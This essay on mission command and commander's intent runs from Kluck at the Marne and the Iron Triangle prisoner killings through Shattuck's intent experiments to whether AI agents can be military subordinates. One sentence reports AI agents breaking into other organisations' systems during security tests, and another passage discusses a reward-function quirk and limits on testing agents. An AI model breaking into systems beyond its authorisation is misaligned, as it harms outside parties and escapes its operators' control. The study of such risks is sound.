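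The order was based on outdated positions, because headquarters had received no reports from First or Second Army on 1 or 2 September. Bülow had stopped to prepare an assault on the fortress of La Fère and was a day's march behind Kluck. Kluck's leading corps were already crossing the Marne and pushing the French flank southeast, as Moltke said he wanted. To fall in behind Bülow, Kluck would have had to halt and let the French get away. He kept three corps driving south of the river, had the rest of his army follow in echelon to cover the flank, and reported this to headquarters and his neighbours.

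Kluck's march exposed his right flank to Paris. Joseph Gallieni, the general commanding the city's defences, saw this. According to *El labrador y la serpiente* (2020), a history blog, he decided late on 3 September to strike the flank if Kluck kept going southeast. French airmen confirmed Kluck's direction the next morning. Without waiting for formal orders from the French commander-in-chief, Joseph Joffre, Gallieni told the Sixth Army to be ready to march by the afternoon.

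That evening Moltke, who now had reports of French troops moving towards Paris, ordered First and Second Armies to stop and face the city. The order reached Kluck on the morning of 5 September, when his corps had already set off south. Obeying it meant breaking contact and spending two or three days in retreat. He began bringing back the units that weren't fighting. He didn't learn about the situation elsewhere until that evening, when Lieutenant Colonel Richard Hentsch arrived from headquarters. By then the French had attacked the reserve corps guarding his flank.

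Over the next three days Kluck turned his army west to destroy the French force coming out of Paris, while Bülow faced attacks from the south and pulled back his right wing without Kluck's knowledge. By 8 September the gap between them was 50 kilometres wide. Two cavalry corps had been screening it, and the British were cautiously advancing into it. Moltke had heard nothing from either army for two days, so he sent Hentsch back with authority to act in his name. Bülow began to retreat on the morning of 9 September, and Hentsch ordered First Army to do the same, giving the order to Kluck's chief of staff although Kluck was only metres away. The retreat ended the German plan for a quick victory in France.

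A school of German officers blamed Hentsch. *El labrador y la serpiente* describes their argument that Kluck's leading troops were only thirty kilometres from Paris and victory was certain until a staff officer threw it away. An official inquiry in 1917 cleared Hentsch of exceeding his authority. Holger Herwig, a historian of the battle, puts more weight on Bülow's decision to pull back. Robert Citino describes Moltke as having more paper on his desk than he could read, whereas Herwig thinks he had too little information.

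In the thesis he finished in 2013, Sonnenberger wrote that Kluck's change of direction blocked Second Army's path and exposed the German advance to attack from Paris. He also raised the possibility that commanders like Kluck "created their own reality" to justify what they already wanted to do. But a year later, in the study of 1914, he concluded that Kluck's decision to continue across the Marne served Moltke's purpose and that Auftragstaktik fully covered it.

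The second judgment seems right about only half of the order, which told Kluck to get behind Bülow and to guard the flank. If Moltke had known where the armies were, he would hardly have ordered an army in contact with the enemy to stop and wait for another that was a day behind, so Kluck had good reason to ignore that part. But being ahead of Bülow did not reduce the danger from Paris, and the further south Kluck went, the more of his army was out of reach when the attack came. His best defence is that on 3 September neither he nor Moltke knew how many troops the French were collecting around the city.

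### Operation Iron Triangle, 2006

On 9 May 2006, American soldiers raided a suspected al-Qaeda in Iraq training camp southwest of Samarra. They belonged to a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division under Colonel Michael Steele, who had led a company of Army Rangers in the battle of Mogadishu in 1993. Steele wanted to clear out the insurgents there, and the operation ended with about 200 suspects detained.

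Several soldiers stated under oath that the rules of engagement for the raid were to kill every man of military age on the objective. Steele denied giving such an order and said that his soldiers did not shoot people who had their hands up.

The disagreement comes from a distinction in the rules on deadly force. American troops may normally use it against someone who attacks them or shows that he is about to. Commanders with the right authority can also declare a group hostile, and troops may then attack its members on sight. An officer who says that everyone on an objective belongs to a hostile group has said something very close to "kill all the men there", and a private may not hear the difference. Neither statement makes it lawful to kill prisoners, because the law of war protects anyone who has surrendered or been captured, whatever group he belongs to.

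One squad captured three unarmed men. Two soldiers cut the prisoners' bonds, let them run and shot them, to make it look as if they had tried to escape. The soldiers claimed that their squad leader, Staff Sergeant Raymond Girouard, and Colonel Steele had given them the order.

The two soldiers pleaded guilty to murder and each received 18 years. A court-martial acquitted Girouard of premeditated murder but convicted him of negligent homicide and other offences and sentenced him to ten years. In 2011 the highest American military court overturned the homicide convictions, because negligent homicide was a separate offence from murder and prosecutors had not charged him with it. The Army formally reprimanded Steele but did not charge him. The general who investigated the brigade's rules of engagement concluded that confusion about them, though unintended, had led to the deaths of at least four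 unarmed people.

American military law excuses a soldier who follows an unlawful order only if he didn't know it was unlawful and a person of ordinary sense wouldn't have known either. A soldier who obeys an order to shoot captives clearly fails that test. The staged escape is also strong evidence against the soldiers' account. Men who thought their colonel had authorized them to kill prisoners would have had no need to pretend the prisoners had run.

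But this doesn't settle what part the rules played. If the squad understood the raid as one in which no man on the ground should survive, taking prisoners at all would have looked like a mistake to correct. The soldiers could have known that the killing was illegal and still believed that their commanders would be glad of it. On this view, Steele's words at the briefing matter less than his implicit intent, meaning what the unit had come to think he valued. Investigators can take statements about a briefing, but they can't easily reconstruct months of remarks, jokes and rewards. The link between the colonel and the killings therefore remains unproven, and no court examined it because the Army reprimanded him without a trial.

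### Reinhard Höhn and the freedom to obey

Reinhard Höhn was a law professor who became a senior officer in the SD, the intelligence service of the SS. In 1956 he founded a management academy in Bad Harzburg, and over the following decades hundreds of thousands of West German managers took its courses. His Harzburg Model strongly influenced management training in the country until the 1980s.

Höhn told companies to stop running on detailed orders and instead give each employee a written job description stating the post's purpose, duties and powers. Within those limits the employee made the decisions, and the boss was not to interfere or take decisions back. The employee was responsible for his own decisions, and the boss was responsible only for choosing, instructing and supervising the employee properly.

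The French historian of Nazism Johann Chapoutot centred a short book on Höhn, published in French in 2020 and later in English as *Free to Obey*. Höhn had written about Scharnhorst and the Prussian army reforms, and Chapoutot thinks he carried mission tactics from the army into the office. As Chapoutot reads the model, the company set the goal and the employee chose only how to reach it. This freedom made the employee answerable for failure, even when nobody could have reached the goal with the money and staff available. Chapoutot also sees a continuity with Nazi ideas about a people who obeyed their leaders willingly, as free men, and so needed no state to force them.

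Reviewers have questioned how much one man's career can prove. Delegation and management by objectives also developed in the United States, independently of Höhn, and Peter Drucker's *The Practice of Management* (1954) did much to spread them. Firms outside Germany that give their staff targets and let them choose the method probably got the idea elsewhere. Chapoutot accepts much of this. He writes that management is decades older than Nazism and is not criminal by nature, although his English publisher gave the book a subtitle claiming that the Nazis invented modern management.

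It's also hard to say what is specifically Nazi about giving people freedom over means but not ends. That describes most paid jobs and, fairly well, Grant's letter to Sherman, and a Prussian officer of 1888 would have recognized it. Some German critics in the 1970s had nearly the opposite complaint about the Harzburg Model, that its job descriptions and long lists of rules made it bureaucratic. If they were right, Höhn's employees had less freedom over means than he promised them.

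Chapoutot's point about blame survives these objections because it doesn't depend on Höhn's past. In Höhn's model, delegating a decision could also shift the blame for it, which American doctrine doesn't allow. An employee who also lacks the German soldier's right to question the objective or ask for more resources can fail at a task he would have refused.

### Sorting the failures

Some of the trouble in 1914 came from a misread intent. Bülow and Kluck both wanted to beat the French and both thought they were doing what Moltke wanted, but they had different battles in mind. This kind of failure is the easiest to prevent. Moltke could have asked each general how he meant to carry out the order, as Grant asked Sherman, and their answers would have conflicted. A commander has to ask early. By the time Kluck was on the Marne, exchanging messages with headquarters could take most of a day or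 longer.

Steinmetz overrode an intent that his commander had explained to him, so a better explanation wouldn't have helped. A backbrief might not have either, since a general willing to hide his headquarters could also have described a plan he didn't mean to follow. Moltke had to reduce Steinmetz's freedom, and the king eventually had to remove him. From a distance, misunderstanding and defiance look alike because the troops turn up in the wrong place in both cases. A commander who mistakes a misunderstanding for defiance will punish an officer he should have talked to, and one who makes the opposite mistake will keep explaining his intent to an officer who already understands it.

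Kluck's march over the Marne could belong to either kind, or to neither. He reported it openly, which Steinmetz tended not to do, and he could connect it to Moltke's stated purpose. But he had also resented supporting Bülow since August and had chosen whichever reading of his orders gave him the most freedom. His motives were probably mixed, and we cannot tell from his postwar writings how much each one mattered.

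Iron Triangle is a case of orders that are unlawful, or that subordinates hear as unlawful. Asking the company commander to repeat the rules might not have revealed the problem, because the squad was the one that heard the dangerous version. Commanders therefore have to find out what the lowest-ranking soldiers think they may do, and to state the prohibitions even when everyone is supposed to know them. Unlike other parts of an intent, these prohibitions can't be traded off, so a subordinate may weigh a lost bridge against a delay but not a prisoner's life against the mission. German soldiers have a legal duty to disobey an order that would make them commit a crime, and Sonnenberger keeps this refusal out of his account of initiative because the law already requires it.

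When freedom shifts blame downward, the subordinate may understand the intent perfectly, share it and stay within the law. The fault lies with the superior, who handed over the decision and the blame for it without the means to succeed or the right to object. One can usually see this before anything goes wrong by asking who would have to explain a failure and whether that person could have prevented it. The two soldiers imprisoned after Iron Triangle do not fit this pattern, because they had shot prisoners and were punished for their own acts. Their colonel received a reprimand, and it is fairer to ask whether that was enough for a commander whose rules, the Army found, had confused his troops with fatal results.

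Kameke's attack doesn't fit neatly into any of these groups. He had permission to use his judgment, was trying to beat the French, and broke no law, but he misjudged how many French soldiers were on the hill. A perfectly clear statement of intent would not have corrected that, although it might have made him more careful about starting a battle earlier than Moltke wanted.

### What such cases can't show

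Hermann von François was a German corps commander in East Prussia in August 1914. His father had died leading one of Kameke's brigades up the hill at Spicheren. François had orders to help defend Königsberg, but he attacked the Russians at the border without telling his army commander, who found out when the corps artillery asked for more ammunition. François won and was not punished. A few days later, facing another Russian army, he delayed an attack his superiors wanted, and they had to press him twice. The battle that followed was Tannenberg, one of the most complete German victories of the war.

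François was at least as disobedient as Kluck, and Kluck told his headquarters more than François did. If the French had not struck from Paris, officers might now study Kluck's crossing of the Marne as a model of initiative. Sonnenberger observes that historical departures from orders tend to count as valid or invalid only afterward, depending on whether they worked, and he wants the German army to set its standards beforehand. Gallieni also moved before he had formal orders, against a flank he had correctly judged to be open. If Kluck had turned back a day earlier, Joffre might have had reason to complain that Gallieni had sent an army after an enemy that was no longer there.

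The armies that kept the records also chose their examples for a purpose. In the war against Denmark in 1864, Prince Friedrich Karl attacked the fortified town of Missunde ahead of schedule, failed, and lost nearly 200 men. The elder Moltke had already written that a crossing there would be very difficult. The General Staff later praised the prince's independent decision and enterprising spirit anyway, because it wanted officers who would act without fear of being judged in hindsight. That may have been a good way to train them, but examples chosen this way don't show how often acting independently succeeded.

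A collection of famous cases has a similar defect even if nobody is trying to teach a lesson. Suppose officers in a war depart from their orders 1,000 times. Ten departures produce great victories, ten produce disasters, and the other 980 each do a little good. Historians write about the twenty, and their readers conclude that initiative is as likely to end in disaster as in victory. Readers would conclude the same if the other 980 had each done a little harm, because they would read about the same twenty cases.

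The record is even thinner for officers who waited for orders. At Königgrätz, General Albert von Bonin had permission to advance but waited for orders from his direct superior, and his troops arrived only just in time to help hold off an Austrian counterattack. Historians noticed his delay because the battle was famous and they could compare him with Alvensleben, who hadn't waited. Most officers who wait for an order that comes too late have no such counterpart, so their delay looks ordinary.

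We also can't rerun the battles to see how they would have gone if subordinates had kept to their orders. Kluck's army was exhausted and 140 kilometres from its railhead before he crossed the Marne, and Moltke had taken two corps from the right wing to send against the Russians, so the campaign might have failed even if Kluck had followed every order exactly. At Spicheren, the Prussians outnumbered the French by evening, and neighbouring French forces failed to arrive, so the victory is weak evidence of how the same habits would do against a more active enemy. The Australian Army Research Centre quotes the historian Antulio Echevarria, who complains that military writers have abused the term Auftragstaktik, some by presenting it as the key to the German army's long record of success. The evidence for that claim is mostly a list of German victories, and the German officers were also unusually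 well trained, which could explain some of the success.

Participants wrote much of the surviving testimony when they had something to lose. Kluck was defending his reputation, and the soldiers from Iron Triangle were facing murder charges. Their accounts are better evidence of what a subordinate could plausibly claim to have understood than of what he understood at the time. To learn how often subordinates misread an intent, someone would have to ask them what an order meant before anyone knew the outcome.

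## Studies of whether soldiers understand their commander's intent

In the 1990s, Lawrence Shattuck, an American Army officer, tested whether company commanders understood their battalion commanders' intent as part of his doctorate at Ohio State University. Four battalions wrote full orders for an imaginary battle. Shattuck then told the company commanders that events had made the plan obsolete, and compared what each one chose to do with what his battalion commander wanted. Because the battle was never fought, its outcome could not bias anyone's memory of what the order had meant.

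Shattuck and Woods (2000), in *Communication Of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, group armies with air traffic control and nuclear power plants as organisations in which a distant supervisor controls events only through the people on the spot. Woods had already found that technicians using a computer adviser had to depart from its planned steps in 78 percent of the problems they solved correctly. In nuclear plants, he and his colleagues saw some operators follow a procedure after circumstances had changed, and others improvise without the knowledge or guidance to do it well. A statement of intent should help with both faults. Because armies take unusual care in writing these statements, Shattuck and Woods hoped other industries could learn from them.

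### Two surprises for each company commander

Two tank battalions, a mechanized infantry battalion and a cavalry squadron took part. Shattuck gave each battalion commander a brigade order, with maps, to defend a sector and prepare to counterattack. The battalion commander and his staff had a week to write their own order, including a statement of intent, and issue it to four company commanders. The company commanders had another week to write their orders, and then briefed them back to the battalion commander. The company commanders thought they were practising writing orders, but the battalion commanders knew the study was about intent.

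After reading all the orders, Shattuck wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In one, something blocked the companies from completing their missions, but they could still achieve the battalion commander's larger aim. In the other, they had finished their missions easily and had to decide what to do next. Shattuck judged that the written intent gave enough information to guide a choice in both situations.

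The battalion commanders saw the reports and said what they expected their company commanders to do. The company commanders then received the same reports and reasoned aloud on video as they decided how to respond. Each battalion commander watched the tapes and said whether the responses matched his own. Former battalion commanders also watched, as neutral observers, and commented on how each unit handled intent.

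Sixteen company commanders each received two reports and made a decision on each, and the battalion commanders accepted 17 of the 32 decisions (53 percent). Shattuck thought this figure was too generous. In three cases the company commander stayed where he was, as his superior wanted, but only because he had misread the information. In three others the company commander chose something substantially different, and the battalion commander accepted it because the company commander was "thinking along the right lines". Without those six, the figure falls to 11 of 32, or 34 percent.

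The coincidences clearly shouldn't count, but the other three are harder to dismiss. A company commander may serve the intent through an action his superior didn't foresee, and the superior seems a reasonable judge of whether he has. Removing only the coincidences gives 14 of 32, or 44 percent.

All of these figures are low, considering that the officers had just spent a week with their battalion's order and had briefed their plans back to the man who wrote it. The backbrief did not prevent the mismatches, probably because an officer can explain his plan well without saying what he would do if it failed.

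### How the company commanders reasoned

The company commanders whose decisions matched began by working out where the enemy and friendly units were. They referred to procedures and to the intent in the battalion order, and they recognised they had to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting.

The others generally didn't mention the intent. One decided to move his unit to a new position without enough time to get there, so the enemy would have hit its flank on the way. A few refused to act until they knew more. Some did not consider information they had about enemy units. Others kept to their assigned mission even though a major event next to them had put the battalion's purpose at risk. Shattuck also found that some battalion and company commanders meant different things by standard terms such as "delay".

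Only some of these mistakes involve misunderstanding the intent. The officer who misjudged the time may have known exactly what his commander wanted, just as Kameke at Spicheren shared Moltke's aim but miscounted the French. The 34 percent therefore reflects every step from the commander's idea to the subordinate's choice. Shattuck divided this process into four tasks. The senior commander formulates and communicates the intent, and the subordinate interprets and implements it. He complained that Army schools gave students practice in formulating intent and almost none in the other three tasks.

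The contrast between the two groups doesn't show that officers decided well because they consulted the intent. Shattuck didn't tell some officers to consult it and others to ignore it, and a good officer may simply consult the intent and also decide well. He also didn't test company commanders who had a mission but no statement of intent. Some would probably have matched their superior anyway, so the study doesn't show how much the statements helped.

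The company commanders had worked for their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months. Shattuck found no sign that the longer-serving ones matched better, which counts somewhat against the belief that implicit intent builds up through time together, as it supposedly did between Grant and Sherman. But with sixteen officers, a correlation must reach about 0.5 to be distinguishable from chance, so he could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Officers can also spend a year in the same battalion without facing many surprises together.

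The main result is just as rough. If the 32 decisions had been independent, the strict count would be compatible with a true rate of about 20 to 52 percent. They weren't independent, because each battalion commander wrote the order for eight of them and judged all eight, so one vague writer or strict judge could shift the total. The setting could have biased the result either way. The company commanders were rested and safe, which should have helped them, but an officer in a real battle would hear his neighbours on the radio and could often ask his commander a question.

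Despite these weaknesses, Shattuck had evidence that historians of 1870 and 1914 lack. He recorded every decision, including the dull ones, knew what the superior wanted before the subordinate answered, and heard the subordinate's reasons at the time, before there was any failure to explain away. In the three coincidences, a historian who knew only where the companies had stood would have wrongly concluded that the officers understood their orders.

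### Why commanders think they have been clear

Part of the problem is what commanders write. Combat officers at two Army schools gave Shattuck contradictory descriptions of an intent statement. One said it should have five elements and another said two, and officers disagreed on whether writing it should be a structured process. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 intent statements, which ran from 21 words to 484, with most between 76 and 200. The Army wants soldiers two levels down to remember the intent, but few could remember the longer statements.

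Long intent statements tend to be long because they describe the method. Shattuck's example is a brigade commander at the National Training Center in California who was proud of his intent statements, but spent most of one on what each unit should do and where. When a battalion commander later asked him to clarify a mission, he replied with some frustration that if this unit didn't get its job right, the task force behind it couldn't get through. Shattuck thought that answer was arguably the clearer statement of intent. In *Commander's Intent: Less is Better*, Captain Joel Dotterer describes the same habit among company commanders, two levels down. Observers at another Army training centre often heard them issue lengthy guidance as intent, until it was hard to tell the intent from the plan.

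The battalion orders in Shattuck's exercise also had very specific sections on method. Shattuck and Woods compare such a section to a single path from the starting position to the end state. The subordinate can switch to a contingency plan if he meets an obstacle the staff foresaw, but for an unforeseen one he needs a description of the acceptable results and the limits on how to reach them. The commander also writes with one situation in mind, and the subordinate has to apply the order later in a different one.

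A commander is badly placed to notice when subordinates misunderstand. Keysar and Henly (2002), in *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness*, asked people to say ambiguous sentences aloud to convey one particular meaning. "The man is chasing a woman on a bicycle" is ambiguous, since either of them could be riding. Speakers consistently overestimated how often listeners understood them. Listeners chose the wrong meaning 39 percent of the time, according to the University of Chicago Chronicle, yet felt sure even when they had very little information. Their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, the Chicago Maroon reports. Keysar and Henly concluded that speakers might learn little about their own ambiguity from listeners' reactions.

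Later work by Keysar's group found larger errors. Language Log's *Illusions of understanding* describes an experiment with Chinese phrases in which listeners understood the speakers 44 percent of the time. The speakers thought they had been understood 70 percent of the time, and the listeners thought they had understood 85 percent of the time. Americans who didn't know Chinese and heard recordings of the same speakers also overestimated how much they had understood.

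The researchers chose these sentences for their ambiguity, so the percentages don't measure how often soldiers misunderstand orders. Hospital handovers are a closer comparison, because one doctor has to tell another what matters before leaving. Keysar and his colleagues found that for 60 percent of patients, the point the departing intern thought most important was not the one the incoming intern thought most important. The interns rated these handovers highly.

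Friendship may make the problem worse. Kenneth Savitsky and colleagues found that people overestimate how well they communicate, especially with close friends. If the same is true in a battalion, a commander who has worked with a captain for a year may grow more certain that the captain understands, without the captain understanding any better. This would fit what Shattuck found about time in post, although his study was too small to confirm it.

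Someone other than the commander might be a better judge of whether an order will be understood. In Keysar and Henly's experiment, people who overheard the speaker and knew what he meant did not systematically overestimate how well he was understood. But *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* describes other experiments by Keysar in which people who knew what a speaker meant by an ambiguous remark were more likely to think that the person addressed would see that meaning too. An officer who hasn't yet heard what the commander wants is therefore probably a safer test reader than one who helped write the order.

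*Communicating Your Intent* (Kalkstein and Gerardi, 2024), by two West Point teachers, applies these findings to Army leaders. It describes a 2018 experiment in which people playing managers in performance appraisals overestimated how well employees had understood them, especially when the feedback was critical. Managers spoke more clearly if they had heard beforehand that employees had probably misunderstood earlier feedback. Kalkstein and Gerardi recommend backbriefs and asking a team what it already understands about a problem. They also say that people must feel safe enough to admit confusion, and that leaders should worry if they hear no complaints.

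### Training with surprises

Shattuck turned his experiment into a training method. After subordinates brief their plans back to the commander, the unit's executive officer (the second in command) writes three to five situation reports in which the plan has failed, or succeeded too easily, but the intent still holds. The commander records on video what he would expect each subordinate to do, and the subordinates record their own answers. They watch the tapes together, and the executive officer looks for the reasons for any differences, such as a disputed term, too much reliance on the written order or an unwillingness to act on incomplete information. Shattuck predicted dramatic improvement but published no trial of the method with his proposal.

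Orvis, Ruark and Ratwani (2014) tested a similar idea in *Scenario-based Training for Development of Leader-Subordinate Mental Models and Cohesion*. They wanted to speed up the learning of implicit intent, which in their view soldiers mostly acquire by making mistakes on the job. They interviewed company commanders and the lieutenants and sergeants who worked under them, and found that many commanders already ran informal "what if" discussions in the field, but tended to ask one question after another without exploring why an answer did or didn't fit their intent.

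The researchers designed a pocket-sized folding card to slow these discussions down. The leader sketches a scenario and changes one detail at a time. Subordinates say what they would do and why, and the leader compares their answers with what he or she would want.

Some scenarios had nothing to do with fighting. In a sample from the paper, the commander's intent is "Mission first. People always." During a deployment, a soldier returns from leave and tells his leader that he saw a comrade's wife flirting with several men in a bar. The comrade is already thinking of ending the marriage. The questions are whether the soldier should tell his comrade, and whether the answer changes if the comrade is about to go home on leave. The written intent doesn't settle either question, so discussing them brings out what the commander cares about.

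In the trial, 166 soldiers in 49 teams at three locations used the card. Some were captains on a course for future company commanders, and the researchers randomly assigned their teams and leaders. Others came from working units and stayed in their real teams where possible. After studying the card and its manual for about 25 minutes, the soldiers filled in questionnaires on cohesion and on how they saw the commander's intent. Each team then discussed a tactical scenario and a social one for 45 to 75 minutes and filled in questionnaires again.

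The researchers measured shared understanding by how closely subordinates' answers matched their leader's. Both the match and cohesion improved significantly. About 70 percent of participants said they had learned something about their leader's intent. Average ratings for satisfaction and usefulness were mildly positive, at about 3.7 out of 5. People who thought they had learned something about the leader rated the method higher.

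There was no comparison group, so the card may have contributed little to the improvement. Captains in a newly formed team would probably get better at guessing their leader's answers after an hour's conversation on almost any subject. Their leader was also another student, with no established way of running a company for them to learn. The match could even have improved because the leaders' answers moved closer to their teams'. All the soldiers knew they were helping to validate a training tool, and they answered the last questionnaire right after using it, so the results don't show whether anyone would have made a better decision a month later. Shattuck's videos are a harder test because an officer has to choose an action and then see what his commander wanted.

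### Whether armies practise what they profess

Training of this kind helps only if commanders let subordinates act on what they understand, and American generals have said that commanders in their own army often don't. General Mark Milley, then Army chief of staff, said, "We preach Mission Command, but we don't necessarily practice it," in remarks that the U.S. Army published in 2019. General Stephen Townsend, who led the command responsible for training and doctrine, said that many soldiers found the idea "confusing or insincere", and that some saw a significant difference between what it should be and what happened. Senior leaders partly blamed years of mandatory training, which had taken away junior leaders' chances to lead and build trust.

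Townsend was introducing a new manual and had a reason to stress what was wrong under the old one, but officers lower down described much the same problems. Doug Orsi and Bobby Mundell, two retired colonels writing in War Room, based their account of garrison bureaucracy on 52 Army War College student papers about mission command and on focus groups of lieutenant colonels, colonels and senior sergeants. The focus groups doubted that the captains, majors and mid-grade sergeants below them knew how to run training at home. When something goes wrong, Orsi and Mundell say, the Army tends to write a checklist and make the whole chain of command approve similar activities. Soldiers had to complete a risk worksheet even before a leisure trip. Orsi and Mundell found more freedom in the field, partly because a commander can hardly micromanage units spread over kilometres of ground.

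In *Transforming Command* (2011), Eitan Shamir compared the American, British and Israeli armies and argued that each had adapted the German idea of mission command to its own culture, and that practice fell short of the theory. *Mission Command in a Modern Military Context* (Nilsson, 2021) draws on Shamir's work to argue that headquarters kept tight control on recent missions abroad because even a skirmish could have strategic consequences and there were few enough fights to watch each one closely.

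In the autumn of 2020, Nilsson, of the Swedish Defence University, surveyed 44 Swedish Army captains and majors on a staff course and received 39 replies. The officers strongly supported mission command, which Swedish doctrine makes the core of military leadership. He asked them to rate, from 1 to 5, how far the Army practised it in different settings.

| Setting | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctrine and handbooks | 3.95 |
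| The wartime organisation | 3.57 |
| The officer's own workplace | 3.27 |
| Deployments abroad | 3.14 |
| Administrative work | 1.57 |

The officers saw mission command most clearly in doctrine, and only modestly less in their own workplaces. The only very low score was for administration, which takes up much of an officer's time. Some officers said they could switch easily between leadership styles, while others thought they carried office habits into field exercises.

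Scores also varied by type of unit, from 4.10 for rangers and 3.49 for manoeuvre units to 2.34 for artillery and 2.28 for air defence. Low scores may be appropriate for artillery and air defence, which have to coordinate closely with other units. An army's average score therefore can't show whether its commanders are choosing the right level of control.

The officers agreed strongly that a commander's personal need for control determines how much freedom subordinates get (4.22). They also said they didn't mind when their own subordinates solved a task differently than they would have (4.24). Both could be true of this group, whom the Army had selected for promotion. But captains and majors are or have been commanders themselves, and some of their subordinates might describe them as more controlling.

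Their answers about failure were more negative. They tended to agree that failure hurt an officer's chances of promotion and further training (3.41), and that the Army preferred established methods even when they were not the best (3.92). Several asked for unscripted exercises with unexpected, overwhelming situations. Some also said that the Army had no common understanding of mission command because the definition had changed from one generation of officers to the next.

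NATO has this last problem on a larger scale. In 2022 the alliance made mission command its overarching philosophy of command. For *Multinational Mission Command* (2025), Sjøgren and Nilsson interviewed 33 of its senior leaders and concluded that NATO commanders lack some of the means that national armies use to put the idea into practice. In *Entering the war machine* (2025), a study of a NATO headquarters, Sjøgren found that staff concentrated on processing, which they called "feeding the beast" and which left less room for new ideas. He also points out that member countries educate their own officers, so a commander can't assume that the staff have learned the same doctrine. René Ochs had already argued in *Mission Command: An Exploration of its Issues in Multinational Units* (2020) that such differences in understanding affect how tactical leaders behave and whether they accomplish their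 missions.

Interviews and surveys record what officers believe about their armies. None of these researchers presented a multinational staff with an unexpected situation and compared the answers, as Shattuck did with his battalions. Sjøgren and Nilsson recommend that NATO commands have their officers read and discuss the doctrine, arrange training in sensible risk-taking, and give orders in simple language.

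## Whether a machine can be a subordinate under mission command

Shattuck's company commanders often chose something their superiors didn't want, but nobody concluded that captains are unfit for mission command. Some military writers have concluded that machines are unfit for it, holding that it works only between people. Others think a machine can carry out a mission order if the commander sets its limits well. In 2026 an American cyber officer argued that the armed forces should command AI agents as subordinates.

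### Bunker's seven verdicts

Bunker, a security scholar who taught at the Army War College, wrote the most systematic early assessment, *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020). He started from the view that mission command is only for people commanding people. Machines feel no fear or camaraderie, he wrote, and don't understand honor or self-sacrifice. According to the Association of the United States Army, which published the paper, he also pointed out that no military theorist had imagined armed robots.

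He then asked whether each of the Army's seven principles could apply to a machine. Viher (2020) gives his reasons in a review of the paper for a Croatian military journal.

| Principle | Can it apply to a machine? | Bunker's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | An algorithm can supply it, and it involves no emotion |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | A machine can calculate the possible outcomes |
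| Shared understanding | Yes and no | A machine can follow the logic of a situation but not its moral side |
| Commander's intent | Yes and no | A machine can manage it only for problems with a clear mathematical form |
| Mission orders | Yes and no | Same as for intent |
| Disciplined initiative | Yes and no | Same as for intent |
| Mutual trust | No | Trust is emotional and grows out of shared experience |

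Computers had beaten people at chess, go and poker, where the rules fix what can happen. Bunker expected human ingenuity and persistence to matter more in war, which has no such fixed rules. For example, an opponent facing fast autonomous weapons might bring about civilian deaths and win recruits from a population that had stayed out of the fighting.

Bunker wrote more than two years before ChatGPT, and similar doubts about intent and mission orders persisted for a while. Fazekas (2023), in *Mission Command and Artificial Intelligence*, still described AI as rigid, unable to understand its context and suitable only for well-defined problems. An AI agent in 2026 takes an order in ordinary language, restates it, proposes a plan and changes the plan when a step fails. Nobody has to turn the order into mathematics first, though the agent may misread it, as the captains did.

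Bunker doubted that a machine could depart sensibly from its instructions. The worry about disciplined initiative has since partly reversed. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems during security tests, so agents now seem to have plenty of initiative but uncertain discipline.

Bunker's negative answer on mutual trust still holds in the sense he meant, but it matters less than it seems to. Soldiers act more readily if they expect their commander to back them, but an agent's readiness comes from its training and instructions, so it probably doesn't need that reassurance. The commander still needs well-founded confidence in the agent, and soldiers can easily base theirs on the wrong things. In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) imagine a supply vehicle that keeps close to the platoon sergeant.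 The soldiers might think it had bonded with him and treat it like the platoon's dog. It actually stays close because a quirk in its reward function, the formula that scores its behaviour, makes it favour familiar data when choosing which beacon to follow.

It now looks more doubtful that machines can meet the two principles Bunker thought they could. A machine can estimate a risk, though it does this badly for rare disasters. But accepting a risk also means answering for the loss if it comes, and a machine can't do that.

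### What tests can show about competence

An army judges a captain's competence by watching him in training, and assumes he will perform similarly in battle. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) examined whether testers can assume the same of AI agents. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified eight assumptions that testers make about the systems they test. Testers assume, for example, that they can define the range of things a system might do, that it will behave much the same on each run, that its objectives stay fixed, and that old results remain valid until someone changes the system.

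Agents weaken all eight assumptions. They choose sources and tools while they run, so the deployed system may differ from the one tested. Each step's output becomes the next step's input, so variation measured on single answers behaves differently over a chain of fifty steps. An agent that remembers earlier work will have changed after a week, even if nobody has updated it.

Richard and colleagues say that confidence in a system requires a claim about what it must do, evidence from tests, and an argument that the evidence supports the claim in the field. The argument is the weak part for agents, because testers can run every required test properly and still not know how an agent will behave on operations.

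They think testing could still support narrower claims if the methods mature. Testers might show that an agent performs well within a tightly bounded mission, that it reached its result by acceptable steps, that software blocks certain actions while the agent runs, and how much its behaviour varies between runs. Some evidence can come only from monitoring agents in service, so officials would have to keep renewing the decision to field them. This is close to the Army's advice to keep reassessing subordinates.

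Richard and colleagues used documents and expert interviews, so their findings cover what testers can justify but not how often agents fail. They also left out how well people can supervise agents, which would take experiments with human operators to measure.

### Command in place of control

Hepworth and three co-authors agree with Bunker that a machine cannot return a commander's trust, but they think a commander can still give it a mission. They want to replace the phrase "meaningful human control", which comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Governments and scholars have never agreed on what it means, and the United Nations expert group on these weapons now uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. Most definitions of meaningful human control require trained operators who understand the system, a way for them to intervene and enough time to use it, thorough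 testing, and a framework of accountability.

Hepworth and colleagues argue that this much oversight defeats the purpose of autonomy. An operator who must be able to interrupt the machine at any moment needs a constant radio link, which the enemy will try to jam, and the machine can act no faster than the operator can follow. Under what they call meaningful human command, the commander states an intent in a form the machine can process, sets limits, and leaves the execution to the machine, which may divide the mission and pass parts of it to other machines. Designers and soldiers shape the machine's constraints and preferences beforehand rather than trying to predict each action, so that the legal, ethical and doctrinal considerations that guide the commander also guide the machine. Soldiers also train with it until they know its limits.

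They illustrate the idea with an invented casualty evacuation. An attack leaves a soldier unconscious and in urgent need of surgery. Enemy air defences rule out a helicopter, so the commander gives the mission, in ordinary speech, to an uncrewed ground vehicle. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one through trees, and a slow, well-hidden one over steep terrain. The commander picks the route through the trees and ranks concealment above speed. The vehicle must report at once if its exposure to detection rises above nominal limits, and must send a recommendation if leaving the route would add more than 5 percent to the journey time. It gives a backbrief and sets off.

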